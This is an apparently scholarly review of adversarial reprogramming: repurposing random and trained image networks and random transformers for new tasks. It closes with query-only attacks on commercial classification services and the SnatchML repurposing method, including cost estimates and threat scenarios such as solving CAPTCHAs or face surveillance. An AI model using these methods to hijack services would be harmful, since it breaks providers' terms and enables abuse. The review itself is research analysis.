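where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. Gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel completely, so r = 0. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and r = 1. The two gradients point in different directions, but one program can follow both without either undoing the other.

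Across their 14 combinations of network and task, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with alignment measured after the program was finished, but no significant correlation with alignment measured beforehand. The main outliers were two networks trained on Chinese digits, which had an initial alignment of 92% to 93% but reached only 19% to 22% accuracy on MNIST. Zheng and colleagues explain that, before optimisation, a network tends to put all the digits into one or a few classes, so the gradients carry little information about the task.

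Englert and Lazić object that alignment after reprogramming is of little use for predicting success, because by then the attacker already has the program and can test it. They also find the correlation unsurprising.

The initial alignment did distinguish random networks (4% to 7%) from those trained on ImageNet (13% to 29%). But this only restates the problem, since it doesn't explain why gradients cancel in random networks or show whether the cancellation can be prevented. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a different way of misusing classifiers, still cites gradient alignment and input dimension as the factors that determine success.

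The same analysis predicts that larger programs should work better. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the program from a frame 224 pixels wide to one 64 pixels wide, MNIST accuracy fell from 90.1% to 76.5% for AlexNet and from 90.6% to 70.6% for EfficientNet, both trained on ImageNet. The networks kept much of their accuracy even though the smaller program had only 7% as many adjustable numbers, which suggests that trained networks supply a lot of useful structure themselves. Zheng and colleagues did not report the same test for random networks, where it would show more clearly how much the program contributes.

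### How default settings disable batch normalisation

All six architectures in Englert and Lazić's experiments contain batch normalisation layers. These layers keep signals at a steady size as they pass through the network. For each channel (the output of one filter across the whole image), the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

normalised value = (value − μ)/σ

During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps a running record of the mean and variance. When the network is in use, the layer uses this record instead. An untrained network has never processed a batch, so its record still holds the defaults of mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the network behaves as if it had no normalisation layers.

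This matters because small errors of scale multiply from layer to layer. Most of Englert and Lazić's networks use Glorot initialisation, a common way of choosing the size of random weights. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, it gives each weight a variance of 1/n, so the variance of each unit's sum equals the average square of the incoming values. ReLU sets about half of these sums to zero, which halves their average square. The typical size of the signal therefore falls by a factor of √2 per layer, and after 50 such layers it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size. The scores for all classes are then almost equal, and changing the program has almost no effect on them. In a ResNet, signals can bypass each block, so they don't vanish, but they can grow because every block adds to them.

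Englert and Lazić correct the scale without changing any weights:

1. They generate 50 images of pure noise, choosing every pixel value independently at random.
2. They pass all 50 images through the random network. The first batch normalisation layer records the mean and variance of each channel and uses them to normalise its output.
3. The next layers receive this normalised signal. Each later normalisation layer does the same, so the scale is corrected at every stage of the network.
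4. They freeze the recorded values and only then start looking for a program.

The noise contains no digits, so this procedure gives the network no information about the task.

Subtracting the mean may be as important as correcting the size, because reprogramming depends on nonlinear behaviour. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and two digits give it values of 0.5 and 0.3. With the default settings, both values are positive, so a ReLU passes them on unchanged and acts like a linear function. After normalisation, the values are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, so the unit responds to only one of the digits.

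### Framing and blending

Englert and Lazić combined digits and programs in two ways. In the framing method, as in 2018, the digit covers the centre of the program, and they varied the digit's width. In the blending method, they enlarged the digit to the size of the program and took a weighted average of the two at every pixel:

combined image = v·(digit) + (1 − v)·(program)

Blending was more reliable. With v at about 4.6%, the digit changes a pixel by at most about 12 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and is only faintly visible. At this setting, accuracy averaged over five random networks of each type was 91.8% for EfficientNet-B0, 91.1% for ResNet-50, 90.9% for ResNet-101 V2, 90.2% for Inception V3, 88.8% for ResNet-50 V2 and 72.0% for ResNet-152 V2. Englert and Lazić did not tune the optimiser, because their first choice of method and learning rate worked.

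The weight given to the digit had a large effect on accuracy. At a weight of about 0.1%, accuracy was between 10% and 13% because the network could barely detect the digit. At 46%, EfficientNet-B0 reached its best result, 95.1%, while the other networks fell to between 24% and 65%. The theorem for two-layer networks also limits how large the data can be.

Blending may work better because the program and the digit combine in the first layer. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image, so in the framing method, filters near the centre process only the digit, and the program can influence their signals only in later layers. In the blending method, the program adds to the sum in every first-layer unit, acting as a separate bias at each position, much as in the theorem.

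Ye and colleagues attribute reprogramming to the same sensitivity to input changes that makes adversarial examples possible. A prominent theory holds that this sensitivity comes from subtle but useful patterns that networks learn from their training data. Englert and Lazić point out that this theory can't fully explain reprogramming, because random networks can also be reprogrammed and they have not learned any patterns.

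### What changed between 2018 and 2022

Four architectures appear in both studies. In the table, the framed digits from the 2022 study take up about 10% of the image's width, close to the 9% in the 2018 study's layout.

| Architecture | Random, 2018, framed | Random, 2022, framed | Random, 2022, blended at 4.6% | Trained, 2018, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
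| ResNet-50 V2 | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% | 95.3% |

With framing in both years, accuracy rose by 23 to 61 percentage points for three of the architectures, so blending can't account for the whole improvement. But the 50-layer ResNet was 16 points less accurate in 2022. Either the new statistics don't help every network, or some other difference between the studies lowered its accuracy.

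Elsayed and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.05 and lowered it over at least 80 passes through the data, whereas Englert and Lazić kept it at 0.01 for 20 passes. The two groups also used different software libraries, which may choose random weights differently. Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 loss function also included a penalty for large program values. If a badly scaled network produces only a tiny gradient, the penalty could outweigh it and pull the program towards a blank frame.

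Chance also affected the results. At the framing setting in the table, ResNet-152 V2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points over five trials. Englert and Lazić explain that deviations this large occur because some trials produce a working program and others produce nothing useful. Elsayed and colleagues report only one figure per network, and another random draw might have given a very different one.

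One could isolate the effect of batch normalisation by running the 2022 procedure twice on the same random weights, once with the default statistics and once with those from the noise images. Englert and Lazić report no such test in their main results or in the appendix of further experiments. Elsayed and colleagues don't say how they set the statistics of their random networks, only that they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

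The best indirect evidence that missing batch-normalisation statistics can cause failure comes from EfficientNet. Zheng and colleagues' optimisation achieved nothing on this network, but it was the easiest to reprogram once Englert and Lazić had set its statistics. The standard AlexNet predates batch normalisation by three years, so missing statistics can't explain its failure, although badly scaled weights still might.

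Poor scaling is a likely cause of most of the 2018 failures, but nobody has proved it. The 2022 result doesn't settle whether good programs existed for the 2018 networks, because new statistics change the function a network computes even though the weights stay the same. Englert and Lazić showed that working programs exist and that an optimiser can find them, but only for random networks with suitable normalisation.

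### Comparison with a linear classifier

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, gets about 92% of MNIST test digits right when trained directly on the pixels. Five of Englert and Lazić's six architectures averaged below 92% with both methods at every setting. The sixth, EfficientNet-B0, reached 92% only with blending and a digit weight of about 10% or more. The trained networks of 2018 all scored 95% or more.

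For most of these random networks, the accuracy therefore doesn't require anything more complicated than a linear function of the digit.

The blending method suggests how this could happen. When the digit has very little weight, the combined image is always close to the program P, and the network's output near P is approximately

N(P + x) ≈ N(P) + (slope of N at P)·x

This is a linear classifier whose weights are the slopes of the network at P. Because the network is nonlinear overall, these slopes depend on P, and the optimiser could search for a P where they happen to classify digits well. The program would then specify a linear classifier indirectly, and the network would convert the program into weights. This conjecture would explain why most results stop just below the accuracy of logistic regression, and why EfficientNet-B0 passed it only when the digit was weighted more heavily.

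Englert and Lazić repeated the experiments on two harder data sets with images of the same size. Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains cursive Japanese characters. The table gives the results for blending at 4.6%.

| Architecture | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 63.4% |
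| ResNet-101 V2 | 90.9% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| Inception V3 | 90.2% | 74.1% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 88.8% | 77.2% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 72.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |

The best accuracies at any setting were 82.2% for clothing and 81.4% for Japanese characters, both with EfficientNet-B0. Both are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the method isn't limited to digits. However, accuracy on the Japanese characters was 16 to 30 points lower than on MNIST, although the attack, the number of classes and the image size were the same.

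### Harder tasks and vision transformers

CIFAR-10 would be a more demanding test, because linear classifiers do badly on colour photographs. Elsayed and colleagues used it only with trained networks. They noted that the accuracy was close to that of typical fully connected networks, and they could not tell whether the programs were not expressive enough or the optimiser had failed to find better ones. Englert and Lazić recommend that future work on random networks try harder tasks and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens.

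No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken up either suggestion. Research on reprogramming images now concentrates on improving results with pretrained networks. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026), for example, reports that recent methods have largely stopped placing a small image in the centre of a large frame and now enlarge it first. One reason is that pretrained networks work best when objects are at the scale they were trained on. Random networks haven't learned any such scale, yet Englert and Lazić also got better results from them with enlarged images, so scale can't be the only reason.

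Existing experiments with an untrained vision transformer classify text and DNA sequences, not images. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) used one vision transformer and three convolutional networks for these tasks, both pretrained and with random weights. Its program gives each token its own learned patch of pixels and arranges the patches into an image.

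Such a program can do much more of the classification than a fixed frame can. In a sentiment task, it could give all positive words one kind of patch and all negative words another, so the network would only have to detect which kind is more common. Neekhara and colleagues note that word frequencies are often enough to classify sentiment and topics. DNA sequences are a better test of the network itself, because counts of short fragments don't classify them well and the network has to use their order.

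## Experiments on untrained transformers

The digit experiments did not show whether an untrained network can do much more than linear classification. Experiments on transformers are more informative because their tasks require the network to combine separate parts of the input. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) got transformers to add ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy using embedding-only training, which adjusts only the vectors at the network's input and output and leaves the layers between them random.

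### Arithmetic, retrieval and bracket matching

The transformers in these experiments use one table of vectors for tokens and another for positions. The network adds each token's vector to the vector for its position and passes the sum through its layers. It then compares the final hidden vector with a third table, which holds an output vector for each token, and outputs the token that matches best. Zhong and Andreas trained the three tables by gradient descent and froze the two layers between them. For ten-digit addition at width 1024 (1,024 entries per vector), they trained 104,448 numbers and left about 25.2 million at their random values.

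In the modular addition task, the network adds two numbers below 199 and gives the remainder after division by 199, so 150 + 100 gives 51. Zhong and Andreas trained on 95% of all pairs and tested on the rest. In the retrieval task, the input is a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then one of the markers again. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 b", the right answer is 2. In the ten-digit addition task, the digits are in reverse order so the network can produce the ones digit first and carry as people do on paper. In the last task, the network classifies a sequence of up to 60 brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

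The table gives the median accuracy over ten random initialisations.

| Task | Random layers, width 1024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

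Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% for the wide, fully trained network to poorly chosen training settings.

Bracket matching is a weak test of whether random attention layers do something useful, because a simplified transformer with a running sum in place of attention got 97.3% of the bracket sequences right. The same network reached only 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on ten-digit addition, so success on those tasks is better evidence.

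The failures at width 16 have two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. A narrower random network computes fewer quantities that might be useful, and it also gives the user fewer numbers to adjust. For ten-digit addition, the three tables contain 1,632 numbers at width 16, one sixty-fourth as many as at width 1024.

Zhong and Andreas also found that the random layers retrieve a value in two steps. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the value whose marker matches, and the network returns that value. This pattern is called an induction head, and fully trained transformers use it too.

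A calculation from their initialisation suggests how random weights can do this. In the first layer, the attention score between two unrelated vectors is typically about 0.4 above or below zero. This changes a position's attention relative to others by a factor of only about 1.5, so attention is close to a plain average. But a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and a pair of vectors chosen to fit it can score above 20. This raises a position's relative attention by a factor of several hundred million, which lets the network single out that position. Training can find such vectors without changing the random weights.

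The size of the random weights probably matters here. Zhong and Andreas drew the attention weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, following the language model GPT-2, whereas Hsu and Lai used a standard deviation of 1 and failed to train a prompt for their fully random network. Zhong and Andreas's success with small weights fits Hsu and Lai's explanation that numerical problems caused the failure.

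### Adjusting only the inputs or only the outputs

Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiments at width 1024 with some of the three tables frozen at their random values.

| Task | Only output vectors trained | Only input vectors trained | Token and output vectors trained, positions random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training sums | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Modular addition, unseen sums | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
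| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Bracket matching | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the output vectors is equivalent to fitting a linear readout on random features, as in reservoir computing. A transformer trained this way mastered none of the tasks. On modular addition, it got almost half of the training sums right but did no better than guessing (0.5%) on unseen sums. If the untrained network already computed sums in a form that a linear readout could use, this experiment should have revealed it.

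Training only the input vectors worked perfectly on three of the four tasks. Of these experiments, this one is closest to what an outsider could do, because an outsider couldn't change the output vectors, which are stored with the model. But it changes the vector of every token and every position, so it is more like the attack on vision transformers that uses a learned image patch for each token than like a single adversarial program. The outsider would also need a way to insert arbitrary vectors, as with Hsu and Lai's prompts.

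The failure on unseen modular sums probably stems from how the network represents numbers. When Zhong and Andreas trained all three tables, the number vectors formed circles. If each number n corresponds to an angle of n/199 of a full turn, adding two numbers' angles gives their sum modulo 199, because a full turn leads back to zero. To read the answer from the final angle, the network needs output vectors that fit the circle. Random output vectors are not arranged this way, so training the inputs alone may only allow the network to memorise individual sums.

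### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to "subspace selection". A hidden vector with 1,024 entries can point in many directions, and the random layers do nothing useful in most of them. Training the input vectors steers the hidden vectors into a subspace, a small set of directions in which the random layers happen to perform the task.

To test this, they fed many inputs through the trained networks and found the ten directions along which the hidden vectors varied most. If the variation were spread evenly over all directions, these ten would account for about 1% of it at width 1024, 2% at width 512 and 8% at width 128. The table gives their actual share after the last layer.

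| Task | Width | Random layers | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1024 | 44.7% | 13.8% |
| Retrieval | 1024 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 1024 | 63.5% | 87.3% |
| Bracket matching | 1024 | 80.9% | 98.2% |
| Memorising random pairs | 128 | 24.7% | 23.4% |
| Writing simple stories | 512 | 31.7% | 17.6% |

In the random networks that performed the four algorithmic tasks, the ten most variable individual units accounted for less than 4% of the variation after the last layer. The useful directions are therefore spread across many units, unlike the sparse subnetworks in the lottery ticket results.

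The hidden vectors occupy few directions, but those of fully trained networks are even more concentrated on three of the four algorithmic tasks. The concentration may mostly reflect how few dimensions these tasks need. For example, Zhong and Andreas show that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can do modular addition with only six dimensions.

In another experiment, Zhong and Andreas found stronger evidence by varying the number of dimensions a task needs. They generated small random transformers with three layers as targets, then trained only the embeddings of another random transformer to imitate the targets' outputs. This worked for very narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Fully trained networks imitated the wider targets much better. Embedding-only training therefore seems limited to computations that fit into a small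 part of the random network.

### Memorising facts and writing text

If random layers supply general-purpose operations but no task-specific information, they should help little with storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas tested this with 262,144 pairs of numbers, each assigned a random answer from 1 to 512. The answers follow no rule, and each takes 9 bits to store.

| Two-layer network, width 128 | Answers memorised | Numbers trained | Bits stored per trained number |
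|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random layers | 4.5% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

The random network had fewer trainable parameters, but this explains only part of the gap. At 2.88 bits per parameter, it could have stored about 32% of the answers. The rest of the gap arises because the vectors store information inefficiently when the layers between them are frozen. The network uses the same vector for an input number in all 512 pairs that contain it, so training cannot correct one answer without affecting many others.

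Soft prompts can also make random transformers memorise data. In the experiments in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, shorter prompts were enough when the data had a low-rank structure, meaning the examples varied along only a few independent directions. How well prompt tuning worked also depended on how the network was initialised. The paper also derives a theoretical trade-off between prompt length and the number of steps the network takes to generate its answer.

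Zhong and Andreas tested language modelling, which needs both facts and rules, by training networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. A network of width 512 with random layers reached a loss of 2.64, roughly the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 14 equally likely ones. The best fully trained networks had a loss of 1.35, equivalent to about four choices. A fully trained network of width 32 roughly matched the random one, with about 0.7 million trained numbers compared with about 10 million.

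The random network wrote mostly grammatical sentences about the right characters, although the stories made little sense. Much of this ability could come from the trained vectors, 10,000 at the input and 10,000 at the output. These can encode which words tend to follow a token even if the layers between them do very little. The loss was also lower with two random layers than with four, so the extra random layers did not help.

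### Random attention in otherwise trained networks

Zhong and Andreas froze all the inner layers together, so their results don't show which random parts are useful. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze different parts separately. In one version, the weights that determine the attention scores stay random, but the scores still depend on the input. In another, called MixiT, the shares of attention are random and fixed, so each position mixes in the others in proportions that don't depend on the tokens. They trained the rest of the network in both versions.

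The table compares them with a standard transformer. In the multi-step task, the network must follow a chain of up to 16 lookups. Perplexity expresses the uncertainty of the network's next-token predictions as an equivalent number of equally likely choices, so lower is better.

| Task | Fully trained | Random attention weights | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
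| Multi-step lookup | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive or negative review | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16 | 22 | 42 |

Random attention weights are therefore not a major obstacle, as long as attention can respond to the input. Dong and colleagues found that induction heads form in these networks too. They also proved that one attention layer with enough random heads, followed by a trained feedforward layer, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. Their proof treats each random head as a random feature. In line with this, MixiT was more accurate at ten-digit addition and bracket matching when it had more heads, presumably because the trained layers had more random patterns to use. The number of heads did not affect how well it classified reviews.

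MixiT's perfect score on ten-digit addition makes the results of embedding-only training harder to interpret. Addition does not require attention that responds to the input if the feedforward layers can learn, so a transformer's success at it is weak evidence that its random attention contains a procedure for adding. Retrieval is a better test because fixed mixing fails at it.

Dong and colleagues also repeated embedding-only training on deeper networks. Accuracy on ten-digit addition was 100% with two layers, 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with 16. They attribute the decline to rank collapse, in which the hidden vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. Their measure of similarity was about 25 times as high in a 32-layer random transformer as in a two-layer one. In MixiT, whose random mixing they had scaled to prevent this, similarity stayed low and accuracy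 stayed at 100% even with 16 layers.

This resembles the problem with untrained image networks, where badly scaled signals made all outputs nearly equal. But MixiT's success does not prove that better scaling would fix embedding-only training, because MixiT trains its feedforward layers, which could compensate for poor random layers. The missing test would apply the better scaling to a deep transformer and train only its embeddings.

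Dong and colleagues also suggest that rank collapse explains subspace selection. Rank collapse could explain why deep random networks have few usable directions. The explanation seems less convincing for the two-layer networks in which Zhong and Andreas found subspace selection, because collapse is slight at that depth and fully trained networks were often even more concentrated.

### Whether the ability is already present

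Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers can perform some algorithmic tasks and only need a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. The opposite interpretation is that the trained vectors are responsible for the performance and the random layers merely process them. The disagreement is partly about how much computation can count as encoding.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method learns a translation between the network's hidden vectors and the algorithm's variables, then swaps parts of the translated hidden state between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the translation is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched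 to any algorithm for that task by some translation.

They also tested language models with random weights on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The untrained models can't do this, yet they matched the algorithm perfectly when the translation was itself a neural network of up to eight layers. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise argues that whether a system implements a computation depends on which operations on the system one allows as evidence.

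Embedding-only training is far more restricted than Sutter and colleagues' most flexible translations. The input table processes each token separately, so it cannot compare a marker with an earlier one or add two digits. The output table is linear and takes only the final hidden vector as input. The random layers therefore have to do the matching in the retrieval task. This is the best argument for Zhong and Andreas's interpretation, and their networks' perfect accuracy on newly generated lists rules out memorisation.

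There is also a strong argument that the random weights contain almost no information about these tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a network contains about the task is then

information = (shortest program without the network) − (shortest program with access to the network)

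On a computer, random weights normally come from a generator that starts from a short number, the seed. With only a few extra lines of code, a program without access to an untrained network can include the seed, recreate the weights and then continue exactly like a program with access. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, an untrained network of any size therefore contains at most a few lines' worth of information about any task, though they don't draw this conclusion.

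In their experiments, the language model Olmo3-7B reached at most 1.1% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems with random weights, and 67.6% after pretraining. Their methods included training on examples and adding trained weights inside the network, which allowed much more freedom than adjusting only the embeddings. A larger pretrained model reached 72.2% with an addition of just 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte.

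The trained vectors for ten-digit addition take up about 3.3 million bits at ordinary precision, while a conventional program for adding two numbers fits on one line. Most of those bits may be unnecessary, but they are more than enough to specify the whole procedure.

The two arguments are compatible because a network can perform computation without containing information about the task. Random attention layers can compare vectors and copy information between positions, and the trained vectors determine what the layers compare and copy. Hsu and Lai's explicit prompt construction uses random attention in the same way.

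*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) found that networks with randomly drawn weights are strongly biased towards functions of certain levels of complexity. The bias depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections and normalisation layers, so a network's design can favour some tasks over others before any training. This is an ability of the architecture rather than of particular weights, because almost any random draw would have it.

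On this view, the random layers' contribution is clearest in retrieval, while memorisation most clearly relies on content from the trained vectors. Modular addition needs both, because the trained vectors contain the circles but the layers have to combine the two angles.

### Experiments that could separate the contributions

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) compared six pretrained layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained only on text, with random layers of the same width. Both were attached to the same small trained interface, which turned strings of bits into vectors and turned the results back into bits. When the task was to copy a string, 28% to 31% of the bits were wrong with random layers and 18% with pretrained layers. When the task was to add binary numbers, the error rates were 38% and 21%. Guessing would give 50% on either task. The pretrained layers helped even though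 the inputs were unlike anything in their training data.

The gap was much larger on a simulated task of manipulating cubes, where one pretrained layer gave an average success rate of 60%, compared with about 1% for a random layer. But that average comes from only three runs, two of which mostly succeeded and one of which failed completely. The interface also rescales its inputs to match the signals that English text produces in Gemma, which may suit random layers less well. The random network for the bit tasks had six layers, so the loss of accuracy with depth that Dong and colleagues found could explain part of its poor performance.

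This kind of comparison also depends on what else the user can adjust. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares pretrained and random layers at identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. For the two larger models, pretrained layers led by 12 to 19 percentage points in accuracy when the token vectors could adapt. When all token vectors but one were frozen, the lead fell to 3 or 4 points. The larger gap therefore reflected both what the layers contained and how well the token vectors could adapt to them.

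For Zhong and Andreas's tasks, the most useful experiment would vary the width of the random layers and the number of trained values independently. One could keep the width at 1024 but build each token vector from only 16 trained numbers, expanded by a fixed random table. If accuracy stayed high, a wide random network would be useful for more than the extra trained values it allows. If accuracy fell to the level of the width-16 network, the number of trained values would more likely explain the original difference.

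Another control would compare the real task with an arbitrary one of the same size. For modular addition, one could shuffle the answers so that no rule connects them to the inputs, then measure how many trained values the network needs to fit the real and the shuffled sums. Needing far fewer for the real sums would show that the random layers make addition easier to fit than an arbitrary table. Repeating the test with different seeds would show whether that advantage comes from the transformer design or from particular random weights.

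## Tests on deployed services, and what an attacker gains

In the experiments on untrained networks, researchers had the weights on their own computers. A customer of an image classification service can usually only upload images and receive a list of scores for each one. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) reprogrammed commercial services with only this kind of access, for $20 to $32 each. However, the services ran trained networks, and the new classifiers were not very accurate.

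### The threats and what an attacker needs

Elsayed and colleagues illustrate the theft of computing power with a hypothetical photo storage service that classifies its customers' pictures. An attacker could reprogram the classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the image puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then create spam accounts while the photo service pays for the computation.

Elsayed and colleagues saw another major danger in attackers using a service for tasks that its provider's rules forbid. *Everyone's a little bit racist* gives the example of someone repurposing a vehicle-tracking traffic camera system for surveillance by face recognition. The system's owner may then get the blame.

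For either purpose, an attacker needs labelled examples of the new task, because the search for a program must measure how often the network is right. The attacker also needs either the weights or the ability to send thousands of queries. The service must accept inputs while leaving the program in them largely intact, and its outputs must distinguish enough classes for the new task. If a service answers only "safe" or "unsafe", a simple label mapping can support a task with two classes but not one with ten. Scores are more useful to the attacker than labels, because a small change to the program usually shifts the scores slightly but leaves the label unchanged.

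### Finding a program through queries

Without the weights, an attacker can't backpropagate, but can estimate the gradient by trial and error. Tsai and colleagues add a small random pattern to the program, query the model with and without it, and compare the losses. If L is the loss, W the list of the program's d adjustable values, and U₁ to U_q are random directions of length 1, their estimate is

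gradient ≈ (d/q)·Σ U_j·[L(W + βU_j) − L(W)]/β

with β = 0.01. Suppose the loss is 0.700 with the current program and 0.698 after a step of 0.01 along U₁. The slope in that direction is −0.2, so the attacker moves the program towards U₁. The factor d compensates for how little of the gradient a single random direction picks up. Each step takes q + 1 queries for every image in the batch, so a larger q gives a better estimate but costs more.

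They also assign several of the model's classes to each class of the new task and average their scores. For example, the average score for tench, goldfish and hammerhead shark might represent autism.

Tsai and colleagues first tested the method on ImageNet classifiers that they ran themselves, without using the models' weights. They chose three medical tasks: recognising autism from maps of how activity in different brain regions correlates, grading diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) on a five-point scale, and sorting skin lesions into seven types. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

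| Task | Fine-tuned network | White-box program | Query-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 52.9% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 76.6% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Skin lesions | 76.9% | 82.1% | 81.7% |

Losing access to the weights therefore lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, later found a loss of 0.3 to 5.8 points on the retinopathy and skin tasks, generally larger when the attacker had fewer training images.

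The advantage over fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks. On the autism task, the fine-tuned network did little better than guessing, and the reprogrammed network was about as good as an earlier method designed for the task, which had reached 69.4%. In the skin data, 70% of the images belong to one class, so a classifier can get a high accuracy without distinguishing the lesions well.

### Results on commercial services

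Tsai and colleagues then attacked two services from Clarifai. One labels images as safe or unsafe for work, and the other, called Moderation, sorts them into "safe" and four types of unwanted content, such as gore and drugs. They also used Microsoft's Custom Vision, which trains classifiers on images the customer uploads, to make a classifier for 43 types of traffic sign. They then reprogrammed that classifier without access to its weights.

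| Service | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, safe for work or not | autism | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.7% |
| Clarifai Moderation | autism | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.3% |
| Clarifai Moderation | retinopathy | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.8% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | autism | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.8% |

(For the Microsoft service, the paper's text gives 69.15% instead of 67.8%.)

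The autism results are clearly better than guessing but imprecise, because the test set contained only 104 people and chance could move each accuracy by about nine points in either direction. They are also all slightly below the specialised method's 69.4%, and an attacker could run that method without any service.

The retinopathy result is weaker evidence. A ResNet-50 that Tsai and colleagues trained from scratch on retina images reached 73.4% accuracy. In the full public data set, about 73% of the images show no retinopathy. If the test images had the same mix, always answering "none" would have been about as accurate.

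For the Microsoft service, the search made a single pass through the 930 training images, using 11 queries for each. It tried only ten random directions per step, in a space with thousands of adjustable values. Accuracy was 48% with one direction per step and 62% with five. A longer search might therefore have found a better program, but it would have cost more.

Someone with labelled medical images did not need to reprogram the traffic sign classifier, because Custom Vision would have trained a classifier on those images directly. The Clarifai tests are closer to a real attack, because Clarifai had chosen and trained the models for its own purposes.

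The services charged about $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, and the attacker needs another query for every image that the finished program classifies, so classifying a million images would cost about $1,000 to $2,000. An attacker who pays this has not stolen computing power, so theft is mainly a threat to services that classify images for free or bundle classification with something else.

### Reprogramming as a legitimate method

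Tsai and colleagues presented their work as a way for researchers with little data to adapt a model they can't modify. Most later work on reprogramming has the same aim. The survey *Model Reprogramming* (2022) lists projects that adapt image classifiers to financial transactions, a language model to biochemical sequences and a speech model to measurements over time. The speech model matched or beat the best earlier results on 19 of 30 data sets.

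*BlackVIP* (2023) proposes another query-only method for adapting models that companies offer as a service, and describes the 2020 method as a form of adaptation rather than attack. Chen, Li and Wu used the technique for defence in *Adversarially Reprogramming Pretrained Neural Networks for Data-limited and Cost-efficient Malware Detection*, turning an ImageNet classifier into a malware detector both with and without access to the classifier's weights.

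Whether a reprogrammed query is an attack depends on the task and the provider's terms, so providers can't treat every such query as malicious.

### Attacks since 2024

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) repurposes a model without changing its input. The attacker sends the model one or more labelled reference images for each class and records its outputs. The attacker then sends a new image and gives it the label of the reference with the most similar outputs. This method needs no search for a program and can handle more classes than the model has.

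In one test, Ghorbel and colleagues used a small network that recognises emotions to identify 40 people. It picked the right person 31.9% of the time when they compared its scores and 56.4% when they compared its internal features, while guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. They also used networks that classify heartbeats to recognise spoken digits, and these were 23% to 26% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. They ran all of these tests on their own models, some on Amazon's cloud platform, and did not attack any public service.

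The method also worked on a ResNet-18 with random weights. Ghorbel and colleagues explain this by showing theoretically that random networks roughly preserve the distances between inputs. But if a network only preserves distances, comparing the original images directly should work about as well. The method's success may then come entirely from the attacker's comparison with labelled references. The paper uses random guessing as its lower bound, but comparing raw pixels would show whether the random network contributes anything.

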